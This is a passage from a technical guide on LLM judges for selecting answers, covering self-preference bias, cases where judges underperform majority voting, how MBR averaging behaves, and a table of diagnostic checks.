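Correcting for length does not fix the judge's other flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found in training experiments that a length correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Even empty or formulaic text can score highly, so people should read a sample of the selected answers.

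### Preference for the judge's own model

A judge may favour text from its own model, but a high score for its own answers doesn't by itself show this, because the answers may be good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own model's answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. If the outside judges average 3.0 and the judge from the same model ranks it 2, the difference suggests self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may accept its own wrong answer only because the problem is too hard for it, so a fair test compares how often it accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts wrong answers from an equally capable model.

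*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in judges that graded answers against specific criteria, using a ratio in which 1 means a judge treats its own outputs and others' equally. One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text they find predictable, so the study compared outputs that were all highly predictable to the judge. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. When judges correctly recognised their own programs, the ratio was 1.88.

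A judge's bias toward its own outputs can also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found that judges prefer models from their own family, including one that adjusted for quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that some judges instead systematically mark their own outputs down.

If a judge gives the same bonus to every answer from one model, the bonus doesn't change the winner when all the candidates come from that model. When candidates come from several models, the judge may choose an answer from a model related to it over a better one. The bias also matters when a developer uses the same judge to compare the selected answers with another system's.

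The simplest correction is to use a judge from a different model family. With several judges, the system can put all their scores on the same scale and then ignore each judge's scores for answers from its own family.

### When a judge did worse than no judge

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as a judge on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. On 30 questions, the judge's picks exactly matched the correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for majority voting and 13.3% for taking the first candidate.

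The test had few questions, and the judge got only three fewer right than voting did. Even if voting had been right on three questions the judge missed, and the judge had been right on none that voting missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in four. On 300 other HotpotQA questions, the judge got 47 right and voting got 46.

| Test | Questions | Judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
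| HotpotQA, small test | 30 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| HotpotQA, larger test | 300 | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-235B judging its own answers | 198 | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| OlympiadBench, Qwen3-235B judging its own answers | 674 | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| GPQA, separate test with a 32B judge | 198 | 6.6% | 16.7% |

The third and fourth rows come from *LLMs as a Jury*, where the model scored 12 of its own candidates per question. They are stronger evidence than the HotpotQA test because they cover more questions.

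The last row comes from *Correct but Unselectable* (2026). GPQA questions have four options, so both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the candidates as well as the judge. The paper's correction raised the same judge's score to 23.2%.

A judge can also do harm by rejecting too much. Iyengar examined a software repair agent with a judge that blocked patches it rated unlikely to work. When the agent produced only one patch per problem, the judge cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it blocked some correct patches that had no replacement. A selector should therefore return a candidate even when the judge rejects them all, unless a wrong answer is worse than none.

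Zhang, Goel and Ahmad propose letting the judge overrule the majority answer only when the judge's choice appears word for word in the retrieved documents and the majority answer doesn't. If neither appears, the system can use a separately derived answer that does. This method raised accuracy on the 300 questions to 17.3%, though part of the gain may come from the extra answer rather than from limiting the judge.

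### When averaging over candidates helps

MBR selection averages a judge's scores over many pseudo-references, which removes some errors and reinforces others. A simple model separates them. Let v be the judge's own opinion of a candidate, including any bias, and let g be the bonus it gives when the candidate agrees with the reference. The candidate's average score is then roughly

v + g × (share of references that agree with it)

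plus an error that varies from one comparison to the next. If those errors are independent, averaging 30 of them cuts their standard deviation by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. This protects against a single freak score, which can decide best-of-N.

The bonus for agreement protects against a rare wrong answer that the judge overrates. Suppose the judge scores such an answer one point too high, which puts it one point ahead of the right answer, and the bonus is g times the share of references that agree with an answer, with g = 2. If 10% of the references agree with the wrong answer and 90% with the right one, the right answer gains 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 points on the wrong one and wins by 0.6.

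When most candidates share a mistake, the bonus favors that mistake. If the judge scores the right answer one point higher and g is still 2, the wrong answer wins when more than 75% of the candidates give it.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every comparison in the same way. A judge biased toward long answers gives a long candidate the same advantage against all 30 references. Using several different scorers can reduce such a bias, as Kovacs and colleagues found in translation, but only if the scorers don't share it.

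Pseudo-references from several generators may help with shared mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, voting over 32 samples from one model was right 43.3% of the time, while voting over one answer from each of four models was right 70.0% of the time. The four models still share some mistakes. When they all agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA.

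### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The winners' scores rise with N, but their labelled quality falls | Over-selection | Label the winners at several values of N and use the best |
| Accuracy levels off although more prompts have a right candidate | The judge accepts too many wrong answers | Measure the share of wrong answers it accepts |
| Answers with the top score are right less often than those just below | The top score rewards something other than quality | Calculate accuracy separately for each score |
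| Many candidates share the top score | A coarse scale or a lenient judge | Measure the tie rate and try direct comparison |
| Winners are much longer or shorter than the average candidate | Length preference, or a real difference in quality | Compare accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter |
| One model's answers win unusually often in a mixed set | Self-preference, or better answers | Have an unrelated judge and people rank the same answers |
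| The verdict changes when the answers swap places | Position bias | Run each comparison in both orders |
| MBR and majority voting return the same wrong answer | Most candidates share a mistake | Add references from other models and test against known answers |
| Selected answers are worse than greedy or majority answers | A weak judge, or a filter that rejects too much | Compare the methods on the same few hundred prompts |
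| Quality falls after a change of generator | The judge's error rates have changed | Repeat the audit with the new generator's candidates |
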